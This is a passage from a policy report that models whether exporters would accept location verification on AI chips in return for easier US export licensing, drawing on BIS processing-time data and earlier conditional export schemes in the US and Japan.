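This total alone wouldn't show whether an operator had crossed the November threshold, which measures the capacity available to customers instead of the work they do. An operator could produce the same total by renting a Chinese company 800 H200s for one month or 400 for two months, but only the first rental would exceed the threshold. An auditor would also need to know how many chips Chinese customers could use at once.

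Customers could also divide their work among providers. A company in Beijing could rent 700 H200s from each of three unconnected operators, and each operator would stay below the threshold if it had no other Chinese customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information to catch this, as banks do to detect fraud. Tang and Tran point out a privacy problem. If a customer can split a job across ten clusters, regulators may need a monitoring threshold ten times lower, which would bring many more researchers and ordinary businesses under scrutiny.

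Private auditors could take on much of this work, along with the routine inquiries about chips that haven't replied. But an auditor that the operator chose and paid would have a reason to overlook problems. BIS could reduce that risk by assigning the auditors itself and repeating a sample of their checks. It would first have to set up a system for accrediting auditors.

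## How heavy the licensing burden must be

Location checks, audits and inquiries about chips that fail to report all cost money, so an exporter will accept them only if ordinary licensing costs more. The formula below is this report's own model of that choice, and its values are assumptions unless the text names a source.

Gain per chip =
(cost of a day's delay × days saved)
\+ (margin per sale × rise in the chance of approval)
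\+ (paperwork saved per order ÷ chips in the order)
− (verification cost + discount the buyer wants for being monitored)

If the result is positive, the exporter does better selling a verified chip under the preference. If it's negative, the exporter does better with an unverified chip and the ordinary rules. The terms mean the following:

- The cost of a day's delay is the value that a finished chip loses while it waits, plus the cost of the money tied up in it.
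- Days saved are the days by which the preference shortens that wait.
- The margin per sale is the price minus what the seller paid to make or buy the chip.
- The rise in the chance of approval compares the odds that BIS allows the sale with the preference and without it.
- Paperwork saved is the staff time and legal fees that the exporter no longer spends on an application. The formula spreads this over all the chips in the order.
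- Verification cost is the cost of running the checks on one chip.
- The discount is the price cut that persuades the buyer to accept monitoring. It can be negative, because a buyer might pay extra to get chips sooner.

### Working through the numbers

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* prices Nvidia's H100 at about $25,000. Suppose such a chip loses 40% of its price a year in value and capital cost. Then

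cost of a day's delay = $25,000 × 40% ÷ 365 ≈ $27

and saving 30 days is worth about $820.

Suppose also that verification and the buyer's discount together cost $500 per chip. The estimates for a network of trusted servers came to at most $125 per chip, so most of the $500 is an allowance for the discount, which nobody has measured. Saving about 18 days would alone be enough to cover the $500, or about 37 days if the chip lost only 20% of its value a year.

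A better chance of approval can be worth much more. If the preference raises it from 70% to 95% and the seller's margin is $15,000, the gain is

$15,000 × 25% = $3,750

which is as much as the seller would get from saving 137 days.

That margin is plausible for the company that designs the chip, but the company applying for the license is often a server maker or reseller. If the applicant earns $1,500 per chip, the same improvement is worth only $375 to it, which doesn't cover the $500. A preference could therefore appeal strongly to Nvidia but hardly at all to the exporter that has to use it, unless Nvidia pays for the checks.

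The cost of paperwork matters mainly for small orders. If an application costs $10,000 in staff time and legal fees, avoiding it saves $1,250 per chip on one eight-chip server. On the 1,600-chip order for Johor, it saves about $6 per chip. A small buyer might face a fixed cost for setting up the checks, which would offset some of the saving.

The formula should count only the days when a finished chip is waiting for a license. Suppose a buyer orders chips that will take six months to make. If BIS reliably decides within 60 days, the exporter can apply on the day of the order and have the license before the chips are ready, so the review causes no delay. If the decision might take anywhere from 30 to 300 days, the exporter can't plan around it, even if the average is 60.

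Buyers may also cancel if the wait is long. If a four-month wait leads one buyer in five to cancel, the seller loses an average of $3,000 in margin per chip, on top of about $3,300 for the delay itself.

### How long BIS takes

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, license applications took an average of 62 days to process in calendar year 2025, across about 30,500 applications for all kinds of goods. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 38 days in fiscal year 2023. BIS describes its 2025 performance as expeditious, since the legal benchmark is 90 days and a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews late in the year.

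The 62-day average covers only the applications that BIS finished. An application filed in March 2025 and still pending in December is not counted, so the average can stay low while a backlog grows.

CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* suggests that license reviews often exceed the legal timeframe. The Washington think tank surveyed technology exporters between January and March 2026 and got 31 substantive responses. Of those who answered the question, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days and 33% reported more than 300. Only 22% said their reviews finished within the legal timeframe.

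*Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports a July survey of 31 companies by the US-China Business Council, a trade group. About two-thirds had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. Most said comparable licenses used to take one to three months.

Both samples are small, and both came through trade groups whose members want faster licensing. Companies with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond. About two-thirds of the CSIS respondents were semiconductor companies, whose applications tend to be more sensitive than average. The surveys are poor evidence about the typical export license, but they may be a better guide than the official average to what an AI chip exporter should expect.

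Chip licenses for allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Semiconductor Industry Association data cited in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (Bloomberg, in Transport Topics, April 2026). The association also told the Commerce Department that billions of dollars' worth of exports were waiting. In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026), the lawyers Timura and Toussaint wrote that processing times had reached their highest level in more than 30 years.

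The table applies the model to these waits. It assumes that a license exception removes the whole review, that BIS would have approved the sale anyway, and that the chip was ready to ship when the exporter applied.

| Review time removed | What the figure describes | Value of the time saved per chip | Gain after $500 in costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | No license requirement | $0 | −$500 |
| 38 days | BIS average, fiscal 2023 | $1,040 | $540 |
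| 62 days | BIS average, 2025 | $1,700 | $1,200 |
| 76 days | Chip licenses for allies, first half of 2025 | $2,080 | $1,580 |
| 135 days | CSIS median, exporters that didn't list China as a primary market | $3,700 | $3,200 |
| 210 days | CSIS median, exporters that did | $5,750 | $5,250 |

The last two rows are based on 7 and 20 companies respectively. All the gains are upper limits, because an exporter can often apply before the chips are ready and a preference may only shorten the review.

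The incentive would be weaker if licensing were as quick as it is in Britain. According to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary*, in early 2026 officials closed 66% of applications for standard individual licenses in their newer processing system within 20 working days, and 92% within 60. Skipping a review of 20 working days, or about four weeks, would be worth about $770 per chip, or $270 after costs. An exporter that applied two months early would usually gain nothing from skipping the review, and would still have to pay for verification.

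### How often BIS says no

Outright refusals used to be rare. JCtrans' *U.S. Export Licensing Backlog Delays AI Chip and High-Tech Equipment Shipments* reports that BIS denied 2% of 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023. But Transport Topics reports that BIS approved only 85% that year. BIS probably returned most of the remaining 13% or so without a decision, and those exporters still couldn't ship.

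Those figures cover goods ranging from firearms to fracking equipment, and the chance of approval depends heavily on the buyer. BIS says that in the last three quarters of 2025 it granted only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List, and that these covered unusual situations such as closing down operations in sanctioned countries. Its discussion of 2025 processing times gives no approval rate, overall or for AI chips.

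The 70% in the worked example is therefore a guess. If an ordinary application had an 85% chance of approval, as in 2023, raising it to 95% would be worth $1,500 instead of $3,750, which would still cover the $500 cost of verification. With a $15,000 margin, verification pays for itself if it raises the chance of approval by just over 3 percentage points, even if it saves no time.

A company with approval in principle may still have to wait for a license. According to JCtrans, Nvidia received assurances in 2025 that it could sell its H20 chip to China, but then waited without any licenses while billions of dollars in orders were at risk.

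### The wait for chips in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the best example of a buyer that had to wait even though the US government wanted to supply it. The two countries agreed on an AI partnership in May 2025. According to The Edge Singapore, the Commerce Department deliberated for months before letting the Abu Dhabi company G42 buy tens of thousands of chips late that year. The UAE's ambassador said the first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

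At the model's rate, a year's delay costs $10,000 on a $25,000 chip. Licensing can't account for all of that year, because companies also had to negotiate contracts, make the chips and build data centers for them. The agreement reportedly allowed the UAE 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Even a one-month delay to G42's 100,000 chips would cost about $82 million, compared with $50 million to verify them at $500 each.

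In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed the license requirement for the UAE government and approved companies. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* notes that everyone else there still needs a license. Companies can ask to join the approved list, and Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) says the Commerce Secretary will decide within 30 days.

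BIS tied this preference to the agreement between the two governments, but it is still useful evidence for a preference based on location because it shows that officials will commit to a deadline for buyers they favor. Giving verified chips the same 30-day limit in place of the 62-day average would save 32 days, worth about $880 per chip, or $380 after costs.

### Early reports from the newly covered countries

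BIS has had too little time to build a licensing record for the five countries it added on November 19, 2026, but the new requirement has already disrupted sales. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the server makers Dell and Supermicro told buyers in those four countries that Nvidia wouldn't let their orders ship. Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. On December 1, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told local partners the suspension was temporary.

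At the model's rate, a finished chip held back since November 19 had lost about $440 by December 5. That is almost the cost of verification, and how long the license itself will take is still unknown.

Companies also lack instructions. A cloud executive told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" for data centers that serve Chinese customers and must get a license within 90 days. Malaysian industry leaders also asked for clearer guidance on the licensing requirements (The Star, *Clearer US chip rules sought*, 2026). A preference with published conditions would help somewhat even if it saved little time, because buyers would know what they had to do.

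Lenders might also value a licensing preference for chips with location verification. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, who thinks money could be hard to raise for projects that rely mainly on Chinese demand or can't show how they would meet the US requirements. The preference could help projects with the second problem, since a bank could check whether they met the licensing conditions.

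A licensing preference would do little for operators that depend on Chinese customers, and they seem to have suffered much of the early damage. TechSpot reports that bankers stopped about $500 million in credit for Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. A source in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might not happen, because operators had reserved so much for Chinese clients. That is one person's estimate, but the explanation fits the Aolani case.

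*B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) describes falling rents for Nvidia's B300, a newer and more powerful chip than the H200, as Asian data centers try to sell their capacity to American customers. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports a claim by the seller GPU Mart that the rule caused a surge in B300 sales.

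When rents fall, chips lose value faster, so each day of delay costs the seller more. But the buyer loses less by waiting, because the chip would have earned less. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, a day's delay costs an operator $72 in revenue per chip, before subtracting electricity and other expenses. At $2 an hour, it costs $48. An operator that already has tenants might therefore pay extra for a verified chip that arrives sooner, while one with empty racks probably wouldn't.

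### When the seller has other customers

The calculations so far assume that a chip waits in a warehouse if BIS delays its license, and goes unsold if BIS denies the license. When chips are scarce, the exporter can sell that chip to someone else. A server meant for Johor might go to a customer in Texas or Tokyo at the same price, without needing a license.

Suppose the preference saves 30 days and raises the chance of approval from 70% to 95%. Those benefits are worth about $4,570 per chip if the exporter has no other customer. If it could quickly sell nine out of ten delayed or refused chips elsewhere at the same price, the benefits fall to

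$4,570 × 10% = $457

which is less than the $500 cost. Severe scarcity can therefore cancel the incentive even when licensing is slow and refusals are common.

Scarcity also weakens the buyer's bargaining position. An operator in Johor that can't find chips elsewhere is unlikely to insist on a discount for being monitored. Without the discount, the exporter's cost might drop to the $125 for the checks, which the same $457 benefit would cover. The pressure to verify would then come mainly from buyers, because it is harder for them to find other chips than for the exporter to find other customers.

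A chip shortage can also block sales to China. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required exporters to make promises about US customers for these sales. If supply is too tight for an exporter to make those promises, proof of location is unlikely to get it a license.

In a glut, the exporter has few other customers, so it gains the full value of a faster or more likely approval. The resale of B300s suggests that some operators in Asia have more chips than they can use, although worldwide demand could still be strong enough for Nvidia to sell new chips elsewhere.

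### The model in three settings

In most destinations, most buyers needed no license from May 2025 to November 2026, so exporters had no licensing delay, paperwork or risk of refusal to avoid by verifying chips. Verification therefore meant a loss of $500.

The main reason to invest anyway would have been to insure against tighter rules. If an exporter saw a 20% chance of new controls under which verification would be worth $4,570, the expected benefit was about $910. But timed location checks can run on existing chips with new firmware, so most exporters could wait to see whether the rules tightened. Chipmakers had a better reason to start early, since the firmware and server network would take about a year to put in place.

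**Malaysia or Singapore in December 2026.** Take the order of 1,600 chips for a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor. Suppose BIS offers an exception that removes a 62-day review and raises the chance of approval from 70% to 95%. The gain per chip is

$1,700 + $3,750 + $6 − $500 ≈ $4,950

or about $7.9 million for the whole order. If BIS offers only a presumption of approval, the exporter still waits and still files the application, so the gain is about $3,250 per chip. For a US-owned data center next door, which needs no license for its location, it remains −$500.

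The Malaysian figure could be far too high. The 62 days is an average for all goods and countries, the 70% is a guess, and BIS's opening summary of the November rule doesn't say how the agency will review these applications. If BIS approved 95% of them on a predictable schedule, the loss for an exporter that applied early would fall back to almost $500.

The ordinary licensing burden is heaviest for exports to China under case-by-case review, but location evidence removes little of it. Several CSIS respondents said that BIS seemed to be holding China applications at the final stage while its leaders decided on policy. More evidence of a chip's location wouldn't settle that policy. If location verification saved no time and raised the chance of approval by one percentage point, it would be worth $150 per chip, which is $350 less than it costs.

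Other obstacles lie outside the license. Tang and Tran describe a 25% US tariff on H200s that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. On a $25,000 chip, the tariff would be $6,250, about the cost of 228 days of delay. They also cite reports that Beijing approves imports selectively and sometimes requires buyers to purchase Chinese chips as well. If Beijing blocked half of the sales that BIS approved, location evidence would have to raise the chance of US approval by almost 7 percentage points to cover its cost, about twice the increase needed otherwise. Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026) reports that Nvidia had already said it no longer sells AI chips to China.

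The table compares the settings. Its last column shows the results if the exporter could quickly sell nine out of ten delayed or refused chips to someone else.

| Setting | Days saved | Rise in chance of approval | Gain per chip, no other customers | Gain per chip, other customers waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most destinations, May 2025 to November 2026 | 0 | None | −$500 | −$500 |
| Malaysian-owned buyer now, with a license exception | 62 | 25 points | $4,950 | $50 |
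| China under case-by-case review | 0 | 1 point | −$350 | −$485 |

### Would a preference keep ordinary licensing slow?

A preference is worth more to exporters when ordinary licensing is more burdensome, which gives the government a reason to leave it burdensome. For an order that BIS would approve with or without verification, skipping a 30-day review is worth about $320 per chip after costs, while skipping a 180-day review is worth about $4,430. BIS could therefore get many more exporters to adopt verification just by letting other applications wait. An officially voluntary scheme would then be close to mandatory, without Congress having voted for a mandate.

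BIS could also lengthen the ordinary queue by accident if it moves licensing officers onto a fast lane for verified chips and doesn't replace them. The preference avoids this only if verified orders take less work than they otherwise would, even counting the inquiries about missed replies.

Officials can delay applications. In July 2026, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely and that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, might be adding to the delays by personally reviewing large amounts of paperwork. Transport Topics reports that Kessler insisted on being able to veto nearly every license and told companies with complaints to call him. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and the White House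 said the days of "rubberstamping" were over.

None of this shows that anyone slowed licensing to promote verification, and the delays have simpler explanations. BIS lost about a fifth of its staff, stopped processing licenses for a time in early 2025 and then went through the shutdown. Warren compares the 62-day average for 2025 with 38 days in 2023, but BIS's figure for 2024 was 60, so most of the rise in the official average came before the Trump administration took office. Still, the legal time limit hasn't prevented long waits, and it probably wouldn't stop an agency that had a reason to prefer them.

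Supporters of a preference can reply that the ordinary rules should depend on the risk of diversion, and that delays should be as short as possible for everyone. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* takes this approach. It applies its lower cap to less secure chips in countries where diversion seems more likely, and it does not require BIS to be slow.

In the model, such a preference could still attract exporters even if BIS decided every application within 30 days. Skipping the review would be worth about $4,070 per chip for a risky order, where verification raises the chance of approval from 70% to 95%, and $320 for a safe order that BIS would approve anyway. Most of the reward would go to sales where knowing the chip's location matters for security. Long delays target the reward much less well, because they hold up safe and risky orders alike and don't affect smugglers who never apply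 for a license.

BIS could also exaggerate risk by calling a country dangerous and refusing most ordinary applications from it. This would create the same pressure to adopt location verification as delaying applications would. A risk-based preference therefore needs published criteria and enough data for outsiders to check whether officials apply them consistently.

A House bill would supply some of that data. The *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representatives Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa introduced in April, says BIS should decide applications within 90 days and must explain any that take longer than 120. Every quarter, BIS would also report to Congress the average and median processing times by country and product type, and the number of applications pending for 90 days or more.

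The bill's deadline is weak, since the Commerce Secretary "should" meet it but doesn't have to, and an application still undecided after the deadline wouldn't be approved automatically. The bill's reports would also give only the total number of denials, so Congress couldn't tell how often BIS refused chips for Malaysia. To show whether applications for unverified chips were being neglected, the reports would need to list waiting times and refusals separately for verified and unverified chips going to the same country.

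## Whether exporters have used conditional privileges before

The United States and Japan have both offered easier exports to companies that accept extra conditions. The US schemes covered approved buyers, shipments to low-risk countries and encrypted data, while Japan's covered machine tools that stop working when someone moves them. Exporters could accept the conditions or use the ordinary rules, the same choice AI chip exporters would face, although none of these goods closely resembles an AI chip.

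### Validated end users

The validated end user program began in 2007 with companies in China. Until then, US suppliers needed a license for most of the advanced chipmaking equipment they sent these companies. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) counts 1,466 approved licenses for such equipment and materials from fiscal year 2002 through 2007, or about 244 a year. Exporters didn't have to apply for every shipment, because an individual license generally lasted two years and could cover a series of shipments from one exporter to one buyer. A special comprehensive license lasted four years, with a possible four-year extension.

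Validated end user status had no expiry date, and any number of suppliers could use it to ship approved items to the buyer's approved sites. In return, the buyer had to:

- certify that it would use the items only at those sites and only for civilian purposes;
- keep records of its transactions and show that it could track how it used the items;
- let US officials inspect its premises.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also reviewed each company every six months. The agencies on the approval committee had to agree unanimously to admit a company, but a majority could remove it.

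BIS approved the first five companies in October 2007. They had accounted for 18% of the value of licensed US trade with China in 2006, so even a short list could have replaced many licenses. Between those approvals and mid-2008, only 6% of US exports of chipmaking equipment to China went through the program, and the other 94% went under licenses. Only one of the three companies approved to receive chipmaking equipment or materials had received any through the program. BIS also issued three licenses for items that exporters could have shipped without one.

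Officials at the approved companies gave GAO several reasons. One company was still upgrading its administrative systems and planned to switch later in 2008. Another blamed a slowdown in its industry. A third said some of its suppliers preferred their existing licenses because BIS had added a paperwork requirement.

That requirement came from a dispute over inspections. In October 2007, China's commerce ministry barred companies from hosting foreign export control inspections without its permission. BIS wanted to inspect under an older agreement with China that required a Chinese government statement about each shipment's end user. In April 2008, BIS asked the approved companies to obtain these statements, although the program's rules didn't require them. A supplier that already held a license could avoid the extra step by continuing to use the license.

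GAO later reported that the two governments reached a new agreement on inspections in January 2009. The 6% figure therefore comes from an unusually difficult first few months and is not a fair measure of the program's normal level of use.

But the program's more lasting weakness was that the companies most likely to qualify had the least to gain. BIS knew the first five well enough from their past licenses to approve them without visiting, and two were subsidiaries of US companies. Their suppliers could probably have obtained ordinary licenses easily. A less familiar buyer would have gained more from the program but had a harder time qualifying. A preference for verified chips could avoid this problem if it let unfamiliar buyers qualify by proving where their chips were.

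The list of validated end users never exceeded about a dozen companies, nearly all of them in China. The status became much more valuable to some of them after October 2022, when the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment for China. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korean memory chip makers with factories in China, received broader authorizations in October 2023. When BIS announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw the status from their Chinese operations and from a former Intel factory, it estimated that the change would bring in 1,000 more license applications a year. That would be about four times as many as BIS had approved each year for the whole Chinese industry before 2008.

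The withdrawal also shows the risk of relying on such a privilege. BIS described the change as closing a loophole and didn't accuse the companies of diverting equipment. A data center operator that invested in location verification could likewise follow every rule and still lose its preference if the government changed its policy.

No data center is known to have received approval since BIS opened the program to them in October 2024. This is poor evidence that operators disliked the conditions, because BIS changed the terms three months later in the AI Diffusion Rule, and once it stopped enforcing that rule, most buyers outside country groups D:1 and D:4 needed no license and had no reason to apply. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did need a license, but their governments were negotiating access directly with the US government.

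### Strategic Trade Authorization

License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) has been open to many more companies. BIS created it in 2011 for specified items going to destinations with a relatively low risk of unauthorized use, mostly US allies. According to BIS's *Export Control Reform Initiative* (2011), the exception's conditions are meant to stop buyers from sending the goods on to destinations it doesn't cover.

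The main condition is a signed statement from the buyer. Suppose a US company sells aircraft parts to a company in Germany:

1. The US company tells the German company how US rules classify the parts.
2. Before shipment, the German company signs a statement acknowledging that the parts will travel under STA. In BIS's model wording, it also gives up the use of certain other exceptions for sending the parts to another country.
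3. If the German company later uses STA to send the parts to a French customer, it must first get a statement from that customer.

An exporter who forgets to get the French customer's statement violates US export rules even if the customer is legitimate. BIS's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* (2014) warns that officials routinely check what happened to goods shipped under the exception and ask foreign companies for these statements. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, also bars the exception for contracts worth more than $25 million for major defense equipment and requires BIS's advance approval to use it for certain military vehicles, ships and aircraft.

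From July 2011 to December 2016, 849 companies used STA, according to Mondaq's *The STA License Exception*. Far fewer companies ever became validated end users. The count doesn't show how often companies chose STA over an ordinary license, because a company that used the exception once counts the same as one that used it every week.

People who advise exporters thought the use of License Exception STA was disappointing. Reed, in *No need to feel surprised by lower-than-expected usage of STA license exception*, wrote that many exporters had made little or no use of it because of its strict conditions. According to Mondaq's article, an ordinary license is often easier to get. This is plausible for goods going to US allies, since BIS has little reason to refuse them. To use STA, an exporter has to persuade each foreign customer to accept a legal duty to the US government, whereas a license applicant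 deals mainly with BIS.

According to the article, STA users also face an abnormally high risk of an audit. BIS audited 50 STA transactions or users in 2017 and found that three hadn't complied. If all 849 companies were still using the exception and each audit covered a different one, about 6% were audited that year. Most passed, so the paperwork was manageable for companies that chose to do it, though those that stayed away may have been less able to manage it.

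Exporters were willing to use license exceptions in general. In one year after STA came into use, companies exported $15.2 billion of goods under license exceptions of all kinds and $7.4 billion under licenses, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*. The $15.2 billion includes exports under exceptions with lighter conditions than STA, such as those for temporary exports and replacement parts.

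STA has also remained in regular use. BIS's *2025 Supporting Statement 0694-0137* (2025) estimates the paperwork for a group of license exceptions and similar permissions, and STA accounts for more than half of the total. STA seems to have worked for companies that ship often to the same customers, because they can set up a routine for collecting statements. A license was probably simpler for occasional exporters.

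### Machine tools that stop working when moved

Japan's export control scheme for machine tools is the closest physical parallel to location verification. Some Japanese tools are precise enough to help produce parts for nuclear weapons, so exporters need permission from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Buyers must also promise not to move or resell the machines without consent. Some manufacturers fit a relocation detection device, which disables the machine if someone moves it.

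METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010), a notice on consent for moving machine tools, requires the manufacturer to guarantee that the device will detect a move to another floor, building or factory. If a factory in Thailand moves a milling machine to another floor, for example, the machine won't cut metal when it is switched back on until someone enters a password that only the manufacturer controls. The manufacturer must get the exporter's consent before releasing the password, and the exporter must check that the buyer hasn't broken its promises.

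This is much more precise than a timed reply from a chip, which might show only the country the chip is in. It is also more forceful, because a stolen machine becomes useless until someone supplies the password or defeats the device. But the device doesn't tell anyone where the machine has gone, so it is more like offline licensing for chips than ping-based location verification.

METI's first reward was small. METI's *「包括許可取扱要領」の一部を改正する通達等の制定について* (2009), which summarizes changes made that November, says a buyer would no longer need the ministry's prior consent to move such a machine within the same country if its owner and user stayed the same. The exporter still needed permission for the original sale.

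In March 2014, METI tied the device to something more valuable. Exporters often want to make "stock sales", in which a local dealer keeps machines in inventory before it has found a final buyer. METI made the device a condition of stock sales to a large group of destinations, and the effect depended on the previous rules:

- For China and India, the change allowed stock sales that METI hadn't permitted before. The industry considered this reasonable.
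- For Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam, METI had already accepted stock sales without the device. There, the change only added a cost.

In 2015, the machine tool committee of the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a Japanese export control body, asked METI to exempt those seven destinations. CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015) reports complaints from a survey of its members. Some said that the device would make small lathes completely uncompetitive on price. Others had no local service network, so they would have to send staff from Japan to enter passwords. Respondents also objected that honest dealers would be burdened because others kept breaking their promises.

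These complaints come from sellers who wanted looser rules, and they show little about what buyers thought. But the contrast between China and Southeast Asia is useful because the device was the same in both places. Sellers welcomed it where it let them make a new kind of sale and resisted it where they could already make such sales. The November 2026 license requirement for AI chips covers four of the seven destinations, so buyers there may accept verification more readily than they would have before.

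In 2021, the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and CISTEC were still asking METI for concrete incentives for fitting relocation detection devices (*移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望*, 2021). They noted that METI had praised companies for starting to adopt the devices in 2007, before the 2009 change, so the hope of easier licensing can't explain all of the early adoption.

The groups mainly asked METI not to treat moving a machine without permission as a breach of the buyer's promise if the device had locked the machine. The exporter would submit photographs of the machine, its serial number and the locked control panel, and METI would excuse the exporter from corrective guidance. The groups argued that a machine that can't cut metal poses no security risk. Exporters of verified AI chips could face a similar problem if BIS punished companies that reported a missed reply. They would then have less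 reason to verify their chips, even if the technology worked.

Machines with the device didn't qualify for easier licensing of the sale itself until 2025. Since May 28 of that year, exporters that hold a particular kind of bulk license have been able to use it to send these machines to a specified group of countries without applying for permission for each sale. METI's *「輸出貿易管理令の運用について」等の一部改正について* (2025) requires the exporter to know who the final user is, get a written pledge from that user, notify METI in advance and then report its exports every six months. The exporter can't use the bulk license for stock sales.

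METI published these terms before they took effect, so they don't show how many exporters have used them. They are an example of how a government can combine a physical safeguard with easier licensing and keep its other checks, since the device replaces the separate application but METI still wants to know who the buyer is.

### Encrypted data

The 2016 US encryption rule was simpler for companies to use. Before then, a company that stored controlled technical data, such as turbine blade drawings, on a foreign server could be exporting the data even if nobody abroad read it. This was a serious problem for cloud computing because providers routinely move and copy files between data centers. A customer might not know which countries its files had passed through, and applying for a license each time would have been impractical.

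Since September 2016, BIS hasn't treated sending or storing unclassified data as an export if the company meets certain conditions. The data must stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and nobody else may have the means to decrypt it. The encryption must follow a US government standard, FIPS 140-2, or be at least as effective. The company also can't deliberately store the data in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo.

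A company that meets these conditions doesn't apply to BIS, notify it or file reports, so there is no official count of users. But large cloud providers, including Microsoft and Amazon, include the rule in their export control guidance for customers. This is good evidence that the option is widely available, though it doesn't show how many customers depend on it.

It succeeded partly because companies had other reasons to encrypt their data, such as protecting it from hackers and competitors, so they didn't have to buy a feature solely to satisfy BIS. By contrast, a 1996 policy rewarded companies for making encryption keys recoverable, which many customers didn't want. It also helped that cloud providers could build the necessary tools once and offer them to thousands of customers.

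The legal risk was easier to control than under STA, because a company can check its own encryption settings but can't be sure that a foreign customer will collect the right statement before reselling a part. A company can still fail to meet the conditions by mistake, for example if a foreign server decrypts a file to work on it, and giving the key to an unauthorized person can itself break export rules.

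BIS could copy some of this in a preference for verified AI chips by certifying whole chip models against a clear technical standard. But the encryption rule is easy to use partly because BIS doesn't ask for any information, whereas someone has to follow up on location checks long after the sale.

### Savings, fixed costs and legal risk

The table compares the schemes. The first two rows split the validated end user program into the periods before and after the tighter controls on China, because the value of the privilege changed so much.

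| Scheme | Saving over ordinary rules | Cost of qualifying | Main legal risk | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated end users, 2007–2008 | Small for suppliers with existing licenses | High: application, records and inspections | Use outside approved sites or purposes | 5 companies; 6% of chipmaking equipment exports to China |
| Validated end users, after October 2022 | Large | High, but existing members had already qualified | Loss of status through a policy change | A few companies, avoiding about 1,000 applications a year |
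| STA | Often small, since allies can usually get licenses | Low for regular customers | A missing statement, including after resale | 849 companies in five and a half years |
| Japanese relocation detection | Depends on destination | A device on each machine, plus service visits | The exporter may face guidance after a buyer's breach | No count |
| Encrypted data | Large for cloud users | Low, since many already used encryption | Exposing the data or key | Widely offered; no count |

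Whether exporters use a conditional privilege seems to depend most on how much it saves them compared with the ordinary rules. The strongest evidence comes from the validated end user program and Japan's stock sales, where companies responded differently to much the same condition depending on what the ordinary rules allowed. The encryption rule fits this pattern, but it also had low costs and little paperwork, so we can't tell from its popularity whether the saving, the low costs or the light paperwork mattered most.

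A high fixed cost matters less to a company that would otherwise need many licenses. For a validated end user, a rough calculation is

years to recover the cost = cost of qualifying ÷ (applications avoided each year × cost of an application)

Suppose joining the program costs $200,000 and each license application costs $10,000. A buyer with ten suppliers, each of which needs a new license every two years, would avoid five applications a year and recover the cost of joining in four years. If its suppliers needed 100 licenses a year, it would recover the cost in about ten weeks. These costs are assumptions, but they show why a program could be unattractive in 2008 and valuable 15 years later even if the cost of joining hadn't fallen.

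The calculation also treats the buyer and its suppliers as sharing one budget, but the buyer pays to qualify while the suppliers avoid the paperwork. The buyer benefits only if it gets equipment sooner or negotiates a lower price. Location verification would divide costs and benefits similarly.

Verified chips look most like encrypted data in cost, because a chipmaker could develop the firmware once and the estimated cost of running the servers is small compared with the price of a chip. Their legal risk looks more like that of STA and the Japanese machine tools, because the exporter would depend on what its customers did after delivery.

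The comparison has limits. AI chips lose value quickly and sell in very large orders, so a delay can cost an exporter more than it would for many aircraft parts or machine tools. Nvidia also dominates the market, so it could bring verification to most of it with a single decision, whereas STA needed hundreds of exporters to decide separately that it was worth using. And an operator can rent AI chips to customers in other countries without moving them, which has no close equivalent for a lathe.

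The figures suggest that exporters are more likely to use a preference that replaces a long or uncertain review than one that replaces a license they could easily get. They aren't comparable enough to predict a rate of use, because one is a share of exports, another is a number of companies, and two of the schemes have no count.

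## Whether exporters would sell verified and unverified chips side by side

A licensing preference gives Nvidia a reason to add location verification to the chips it sells to a Malaysian company, but not to the ones it sells in Texas or Tokyo. Nvidia could put the feature on every chip anyway to avoid offering two kinds. Or it could sell verified chips where they make licensing easier and unverified chips everywhere else. The choice affects security because a smuggler who can buy unverified chips doesn't need to defeat the verification.

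### One version or two

A simple rule describes the seller's choice. It is this report's own model, and its figures are assumptions unless the text names a source. Putting the feature on every chip is cheaper when

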